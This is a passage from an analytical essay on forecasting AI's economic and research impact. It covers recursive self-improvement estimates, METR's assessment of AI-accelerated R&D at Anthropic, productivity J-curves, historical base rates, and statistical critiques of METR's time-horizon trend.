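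Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then 223, then 1,429 over three years. Annual growth in the total rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold, although neither company is growing at a faster rate. The acceleration ends once the faster-growing company accounts for nearly all of the total, and would end sooner if that company's growth slowed.

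Because of computer networks, a software revolution would probably spread faster than electricity did. But networks don't make it much more likely that someone will invent something important enough to start one.

### Automating invention

AI could change the odds more directly by doing research. Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that industrial revolutions have also brought new methods of invention. He thinks AI is such a method because it offers new ways of coming up with ideas. In Weitzman's terms, AI could test combinations that people don't have time to try.

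Tom Davidson, who wrote the report on explosive growth, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that only a few dozen people may be responsible for the biggest innovations in AI. If an AI could match them, he says, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it, and each generation could help design a better one.

The idea that a technology can help to improve itself is not new. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity makes this point and complains that the debate has become "dramatically oversimplified". People use iron tools to make iron, and they have designed chips on computers for decades, without either process running away. Whether such a process runs away depends on how strong the feedback is.

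Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure this using a loop with three links. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power for the same result. These make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its three links. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or computers, whereas if it is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

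For the first link, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort brings about 1% more efficiency. (That puts AI between chips and the average industry.) They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate that the second link has a strength of about 6.5. Nobody has a good estimate for the third link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be:

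1 × 6.5 × third link > 1, so third link > 0.15.

In other words, each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably not sustaining itself over that period.

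A loop can still matter a great deal below the threshold. At 9% a point its strength is about 0.56. Extra research effort that would once have brought a 1% gain in efficiency now brings a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3%.

AI would then more than double the effect of any increase in research effort, but progress would still depend on people and companies continuing to increase that effort.

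The estimate is also fragile. If algorithmic efficiency has recently been growing sixfold a year and research effort only threefold, the first link rises from 1 to about 1.6 and the threshold falls to just over 9%, about where the loop seems to be. If effort has instead grown fivefold a year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Cunningham and colleagues note that effort may have grown faster, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. They also think the third link is getting stronger, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, the value for the latest few points could be much higher than the average over all 16.

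Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates imply that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but they differ so much that the size of the shortfall remains very uncertain.

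### How much AI is helping AI companies

More evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, its staff found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but called that figure very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

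The result is important but hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The benchmarks also favour tasks with easily verified answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. The speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

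Anthropic seems to take the possibility seriously. In a filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. This was partly a forecast, because the company said it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

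Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who did not take part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the speed-up compounded, simple extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. But in Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with a strength of one half is enough to double the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Growth speeds up while the loop is strengthening, then settles at the higher rate, so one observed doubling could occur with or without an explosion.

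AI laboratories' own reports of automation are weaker evidence. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, up from a "low single-digits" percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also said its staff were producing eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) of METR argues that this increase implies AI more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good and concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

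The answer depends on how much of research is coding. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power s, where s is the weight of coding in research. Eight times as much code then doubles output if s is a third (8^(1/3) = 2), but raises it by only about 50% if s is a fifth. Both figures would be lower if the code were longer or worse.

Staff estimates are even less reliable. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees using its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. It had already criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey when reviewing the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). In METR's own randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed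 it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The trial still shows that people can misjudge both whether AI helps them and by how much.

### Computers and the productivity figures

A revolution has to reach beyond AI laboratories, and computers are a discouraging precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), by the economist Robert Gordon, makes the fullest case that computing has disappointed. By his figures, US total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, but by only 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, as computers spread through offices. Growth rose to 1.0% a year from 1994 to 2004, as the internet arrived, then fell to 0.4% over the next decade. Gordon concludes that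 electric light, running water and similar inventions were one-off improvements that computing hasn't matched.

One reply is that the steam engine, the technology most closely associated with the Industrial Revolution, would have failed the same test in 1820. Kishtainy recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect the total. Computers raised productivity more quickly than steam did.

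The productivity J-curve is another explanation. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For one year, it moves ten of them from production to redesigning the business around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, and because official statistics don't count the redesign as output, measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the true gain is 15% and results from the previous year's redesign. On a graph, the dip and recovery look roughly like a J.

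Factories went through something similar with electricity. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, developed this account and estimated that counting the hidden investment around computers would make US productivity in 2017 15.9% higher than the official figure. This correction is substantial, but it doesn't resolve Gordon's puzzle. Spread over thirty or forty years, it adds 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about a third of the difference between growth before 1970 and growth in the two decades after.

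The J-curve can also be used to excuse too much, because a technology that will eventually raise productivity can look the same during the dip as one that never will. It is a useful prediction only if it specifies when the upturn should come. There is some evidence of the dip for AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, found that manufacturers who adopted AI tended to lose productivity at first. The upturn is still mostly an expectation. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

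Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that such delays can stretch adoption over decades, however fast invention goes. Organisations have to change their habits, and in risky settings they have good reasons to be careful. One example is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in development, but when researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Faster invention would not have helped the hospital discover these failures sooner.

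The argument works well for hospitals but less well for AI laboratories. An AI company that uses its own model to write code doesn't need a regulator's approval or changes at other organisations, and its mistakes usually do less harm than a doctor's. It can adopt an invention almost as soon as it makes it, and AI is the industry where adoption feeds back into invention. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be wrong about the pace of AI research even if they are right about nearly every other workplace.

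Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a test, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in the narrow kind, which might bring a burst of new mathematics while most offices and building sites changed slowly. They also list possible obstacles to even the narrow kind, including shortages of computing power for experiments and opposition to data centres. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

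### Which past cases resemble AI?

The precedents so far have mostly been general-purpose technologies, which makes slow change look normal. Other groupings give very different base rates. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies from the last ten thousand years or so, including writing, the printing press and the computer. Nearly all eventually changed how most of an economy or society worked, partly because they were chosen for having done so. Only four (domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the steam engine and the factory) belong to the two great accelerations in growth.

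One could instead group AI with past predictions of upheaval. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that people's children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1964 a committee of prominent Americans warned President Johnson that automation was about to break the link between jobs and income, but by 1969 unemployment had fallen to 3.5%. People who favour this grouping sometimes define it as failed predictions, which guarantees a base rate of zero. A fair grouping would also include the predictions that came true, and should be compared with failed predictions that little would change. In 1998, for example, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine.

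Nobody has compiled a complete list of such predictions, so the third row of this table uses invented numbers.

| Past cases | Outcome counted | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 general-purpose technologies | Changed most of an economy or society, often over decades | Nearly all |
| The same 24 | Belonged to a great acceleration in growth | 4 in 24, or 17% |
| 40 predictions of upheaval (invented) | Came true | 3 in 40, or 7.5% |
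| The last 100 centuries | A much faster mode of growth began | 2 in 100, or 2% a century |

The rates differ partly because they count different things. The last row gives a rate per century, while the others give a rate per technology or prediction. At the rate in the first row, an AI revolution is very likely, and someone who calls AI a normal technology can accept that. The remaining dispute is about how long the revolution takes and whether growth speeds up.

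Small changes to a class can also change its rate. Suppose six of the 40 invented predictions concerned products that millions of people already used, and two of those six came true. Limiting the class to those six raises the rate from 7.5% to 33%. The smaller class is more like AI, but one more success or failure would change its rate a lot.

The last row leaves out changes in conditions that can make a revolution more likely, as seems to have happened with farming. People had lived for nearly 300,000 years without farming, so a forecaster using that record would have put its chances near zero in any given millennium. Then, within about 7,000 years, people in at least six separate regions began to farm, including the Middle East, China, Mexico and New Guinea. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age had been too dry and too variable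 for farming, and that farming became more likely across the world once the climate grew warmer and steadier.

This is the best historical support for thinking that computing could have made another revolution more likely. It doesn't show that computing has done so, because many other changes in conditions led to nothing comparable. It also doesn't give reason to expect an abrupt change. Farming spread across Europe at only about a kilometre a year, so even a change that large took thousands of years to cross a continent.

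A good reason to compare AI with one class of past technologies rather than another is that AI shares the causes behind that class's outcome. General-purpose technologies spread slowly because people had to reorganise their work. Most businesses that adopt AI face the same task, so these technologies are a sensible guide to its adoption. Farming sped up growth through Kremer's feedback between people and ideas, and AI shares that cause only if the ideas it helps produce in turn help it produce more. The case for putting AI in the same class as farming therefore depends on the strength of this loop, which cannot be measured by classifying past technologies.

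### Reasoning from causes

Some forecasters prefer not to look for precedents. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), formerly of Epoch AI, distinguishes two ways of forecasting what AI will do. One extrapolates from what AI can do today, and the other starts from how difficult each task is and what resources it would need. Erdil accepts that the first is often better for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but thinks it fails for tasks AI can't yet do at all. He argues that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks of this second kind.

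Several recent accounts of what computers can do soon became outdated. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well where programmers could write out rules for each situation, but deep learning soon made that a poor guide. Later economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, just before AI systems began producing text and images. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or making images.

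Erdil applies the same criticism to Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, about 20% of tasks are open to automation, and automating them is worth the cost in 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Costs on those tasks fall by about 15%, which makes them about 17.6% more productive:

0.20 × 0.23 × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%.

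Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better version of today's language models. But the 20% is the share of tasks that language models could do when researchers made the estimate. If AI could do 60% of tasks and firms automated half of those, the same savings would give 0.6 × 0.5 × 17.6%, or about 5%. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the result depends on what we assume AI will be able to do.

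Erdil's own method starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do everything people do. He estimates that developers already have enough computing power to match a brain, and enough data for most tasks, so they lack only the right learning algorithm. Finding it might take between 10^30 operations, about the most that AI could have used so far, and 10^45, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 steps, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

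The answer depends heavily on a range that nobody can check. With an upper limit of 10^36, the same reasoning gives 3 steps out of 6, or 50%. Erdil is right that extrapolating from present uses leaves out new abilities, but his alternative mainly shows that human-level AI by 2030 isn't absurd, and it can't narrow the odds much further.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a different view in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a steady line on a graph will often continue for another year or two, but say nobody knows what an AI will be able to do when the line reaches a given height. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Researchers could project its fall quite well, but they couldn't have said in advance which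 perplexity would correspond to a given level of skill at chess.

This limits what trends can show, for optimists and pessimists alike. If nobody knows where on the line AI becomes dangerous, nobody knows that the line will reach that point soon. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they don't know the timing, and say their book makes only the predictions that seem easier to them. The argument is weaker for measures closer to what people care about. The length of the programming jobs AI can finish is a better guide to its effect on programmers than perplexity is, though it doesn't show how many firms will let AI do those jobs.

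The main objection to reasoning from causes is that forecasters get few chances to discover that a theory is wrong. Someone extending a trend in monthly data can learn from mistakes twelve times a year, while someone with a theory of what intelligence requires may wait decades for one result. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was reasoning from causes and understood the technology as well as anyone alive, yet his theory seemed convincing until well after it had begun to fail.

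Causal theories are easier to trust when they depend on quantities that researchers can measure before the final outcome. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of the data they would need from AI companies, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided between people and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies could measure most of these now.

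## What can be learned from so few AI data points?

Researchers have measured most AI abilities for only a few years. Even if the underlying process stays the same, a trend estimated from such a short record can easily be wrong, and the error grows as a forecaster extends the trend further. Older technologies with longer records show roughly how fast this error grows.

### The cost of a short record

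Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effect of a shock lasts, because a factory that finds a cheaper process this year still has it next year.

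A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m years and extends it τ years into the future. In units of one year's random variation, the variance of the forecast error is

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from errors in estimating the drift. An error of 1% a year grows to about 10% after ten years, and because variance is measured in squared units, this term grows with the square of τ.

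The variance of a ten-year forecast is 10 + 100/5 = 30 units with five years of data and 10 + 100/50 = 12 units with fifty. Misjudging the trend accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the first case and a sixth in the second.

The forecaster also has to estimate how large the shocks usually are, which is hard to do from five years of data. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this doubles the variance with five years of data but adds only 4% with fifty. For a technology whose costs vary as much as those of solar panels, five years of data give a 95% range for the cost in ten years that runs from about a tenth of the forecast to ten times the forecast. Fifty years of data narrow the range to between about a third of the forecast and three times the forecast.

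Taking more measurements within the same five years hardly helps. With monthly data, m is 60 and τ is 120, so the formula gives 120 + 14,400/60 = 360 units. But a monthly shock has a twelfth of the variance of a yearly one, so this equals 30 yearly units, the same as before. Monthly data improve the estimate of the shocks, but the estimate of the drift in this model depends only on the first and last values. If AI progress works similarly, we would learn little more about the long-run trend from fifty new models in a year than from five.

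Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each past year, using only the five previous yearly changes, and comparing them with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tended to follow good years. Forecasts based on longer records, of up to sixteen years, had smaller errors.

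The test somewhat favored extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies those would be.

The formula also assumes that the process does not change. The real cost records contain structural breaks, so the measured errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond concluded that these breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is encouraging for trend extrapolation in general, but less so for AI, because none of the 53 technologies could take over the research that improved it.

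### How METR measures AI

The best-known AI trend is METR's, which tracks the time horizons of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task, not the time the AI takes.

METR starts with a set of software and research tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a person a few seconds. Others, such as writing a program to convert data between formats, take about an hour. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

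Skilled professionals then attempt most of the tasks while METR times them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

Next, each AI attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results for each AI:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

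where t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the AI succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, so the fitted horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025. By extending the line, they estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. That range accounts for noise in the data but not for a future change in the trend or a mismatch between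 METR's tasks and real work, which they considered larger sources of uncertainty.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using an enlarged set of tasks. The table compares some of them with the old ones.

| AI | Release date | Horizon on the first task set | Horizon on the enlarged set | 95% range on the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
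| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had raised the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. With the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

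### Counting the data

The original trend line was based on 12 frontier models (those among the most capable at release), only seven of which dated from 2024 or 2025. METR re-estimated 14 models for the enlarged task set. By October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) could use 26 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR lacks the staff to test every model, so it measures some late and skips others.

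The enlarged set has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more, and METR rates five of those at exactly eight hours, so at most 26 can take more than 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said the set was already nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost every task in it.

METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding, follows METR in leaving models above that level out of its trend. The rule is sensible, but it removes the models that would best show whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down. The paper also repeatedly resamples the models to calculate ranges for when AI will reach various horizons. These ranges cover uncertainty about which models to include but not about the tasks.

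The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and about 29% of all task lengths are experts' estimates. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours might take two hours or thirty. The longest listed times are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if someone has overestimated its length. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

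Even an accurate measure of how long a task takes people depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a few real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AIs performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

A few tasks can also change a result substantially. When METR left out the tasks with public descriptions, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from four machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.5's average success rate on them was 25%, and Opus 4.6's was about 97%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the results were legitimate.

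The shape of the fitted curve can also give a strictly better AI a lower score. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because METR's curve puts the chance of success on very easy tasks at almost 100%. When an AI occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to be shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

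Errors of this size matter less for forecasts than one might expect, as long as they affect all models equally. If horizons double every four months, the difference between 12 hours and 7 hours shifts a forecast by only about three months. Even a tenfold error, which equals about 3.3 doublings, shifts it by only about two years if horizons double every seven months.

An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect grows with each doubling. When METR enlarged the task set, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The AIs themselves had not changed, though the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. Ten doublings take about 4.5 years at the first rate and 3.6 at the second.

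### Why 15 models are not 15 observations

Fifteen separate experiments provide more information than 15 similar readings from one experiment, and AI models are closer to the second case. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists 15 frontier models from METR's data. OpenAI made eleven of them, Anthropic three and xAI one, and the list includes two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart.

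Companies also copy what works. After OpenAI released o1, its competitors soon trained reasoning models of their own. Leading models have kept that improvement since, so in Farmer and Lafond's terms, the discovery was one lasting shock. A dozen such models may provide a dozen measurements of how capable AI has become, but only about one observation of how the discovery of an important new training method affects the trend.

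AI models also tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that success on tasks had an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. So if METR happened to choose tasks that suit AI, every model's horizon would be too long.

A shared error that raises every model's horizon by half doesn't change the slope of the trend, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any one model. But this holds only if the error affects old and new models equally. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the slope became steeper.

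Repeated attempts add less information than their number suggests, too. If attempts at a task were independent, METR's curves would imply that an AI gets the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this actually happened 83% of the time. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, for example, eight attempts would be worth only

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent ones. Running each AI eighty times instead of eight would barely raise this number, which could never exceed 2.

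Forecasting methods can have the same problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two ways of predicting costs from short records. One assumes costs fall at a constant rate over time, and the other assumes they fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. So if two people extend METR's data by different methods and reach the same date, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

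### Four curves through the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) asked whether METR's results show which kind of curve AI progress follows. Moss used a statistical method from educational testing that gives each student an ability score and each exam question a difficulty, treating AIs as the students and tasks as the questions. Unlike METR's method, this method allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

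Moss then tried four curves for how ability rises over time. A straight line produces exponential growth in horizons, and a quadratic curve produces superexponential growth. A power law can speed up or slow down, and the fourth curve levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

| Shape of the ability curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon | 95% range for a 125-year horizon |
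|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | |

Moss chose a 125-year horizon because some forecasters treat it as the point at which AI could automate coding. Getting there from a one-month horizon is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. At Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, they take just under four years, which matches the dates in the first row. On the quadratic curve, they take about two years because each doubling is faster than the last.

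The 95% ranges are misleading when read separately. Each depends on its own curve being correct, and the data give almost no help in choosing the curve. If all four curves are plausible, the range runs from 2028 to never. Moss says that even the individual ranges are too narrow, because the method treats the human times as exact.

Moss compared the curves by how well each predicts results left out of the fit. Those results come from the same period as the rest, so a curve can predict them well and still be badly wrong about 2030. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. The fitted estimate of that date was practically the same as Moss's starting assumption, so the data had contributed almost nothing to it.

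In the comments, Kwa suggested that adding older models would help rule out some of the curves, as METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. The older models added a visible kink in the trend that none of the smooth curves handled well, and a longer record is less useful when the process has changed partway through.

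Moss also claimed METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5. But Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model whose 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suggested the gap came from how each model treated tasks whose lengths were only estimates. Moss accepted part of the criticism, and thought that with the available data, 80% horizons depended heavily on prior assumptions.

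Changing the measure can alter the trend even more than changing the curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed, so the required reliability falls as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The case for the new measure is reasonable, since people also fail long tasks and, going by METR's data, would succeed at only 22% of 16-hour ones. But METR has warned that the people it timed had weak incentives to finish long tasks, which would make AI look better by comparison.

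The same post compared exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. On METR's 50% horizon, the evidence favoured exponential growth by only 0.55 to 0.45. On the new measure, it favoured hyperbolic growth by 0.99 to 0.01. The post warns that these results depend heavily on which few models one includes, so the 0.99 to 0.01 ratio is much less decisive than it looks.

### A ceiling that did not last

Ge and colleagues used the 15 frontier models to argue that AI progress might be levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had begun to slow eight months before they published. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

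The new S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their S-curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, and then scored both curves by the same measure. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to errors of the same percentage.

When errors are scored in minutes, the result depends mostly on how well a curve matches the last few models and very little on the first several years. If a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 20%, the squared error is about 1,200. If it gives GPT-4 a horizon twice as long as the true 5.4 minutes, the squared error is only 29. The S-curve also had three adjustable numbers, while the other curve had two, and neither was tested on models it had not been fitted to.

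Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling of their S-curve, but we can estimate it. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's first task set, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 in July, so the curve was probably at about 100 minutes in early June. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest of the 15 models and scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. That score alone is weak evidence against the ceiling, because its 95% range started at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 shows that AI progress did not level off at three hours. Its 12-hour horizon is more than three times the ceiling, and even the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is about twice the ceiling. The newer task set raised some scores, but the largest recent increase in METR's table was 55%, too small to account for 12 hours.

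Their second model is more interesting because it proposes a mechanism for continued growth. It treats an AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. When the first curve levels off, ability can keep growing because of the second. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning.

Ge and colleagues also prove that the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection point, keeps growing until the last one, and then levels off. Total ability would therefore look roughly exponential for a long time, as in Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, except that this series of curves ends.

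Suppose three components each double every year until they level off. Total ability first grows eightfold a year, then fourfold after one component levels off, then twofold, and then hardly at all. The growth rate in the theorem can only fall, because all the components are present from the start. METR's horizons, however, grew faster after 2024. A new component that nobody had counted could explain this, as reasoning does in the fitted model. But if new components can appear, the theorem no longer shows when growth will end.

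The two-part model has been only partly tested. Ge and colleagues say that it gives about the same forecasts as METR's exponential curve until July 2026, then levels off. With a seven-month doubling time, both would have put the frontier at roughly four hours in February 2026, about a third of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, so the model's forecast was too low even before its plateau began. METR's data can't show whether the plateau arrived on time, because Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's task set two months earlier.

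Ge and colleagues said that their aim was only "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The paper achieves that aim by fitting a curve that levels off to a dozen or so points that many people had read as clear evidence of exponential growth. Progress soon passed the curve's three-hour ceiling, which shows that a curve can fit 15 points closely and still predict poorly. This doesn't vindicate the exponential curve, which was also too low. A later version for a machine-learning conference is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which claims more than the analysis can support.

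### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

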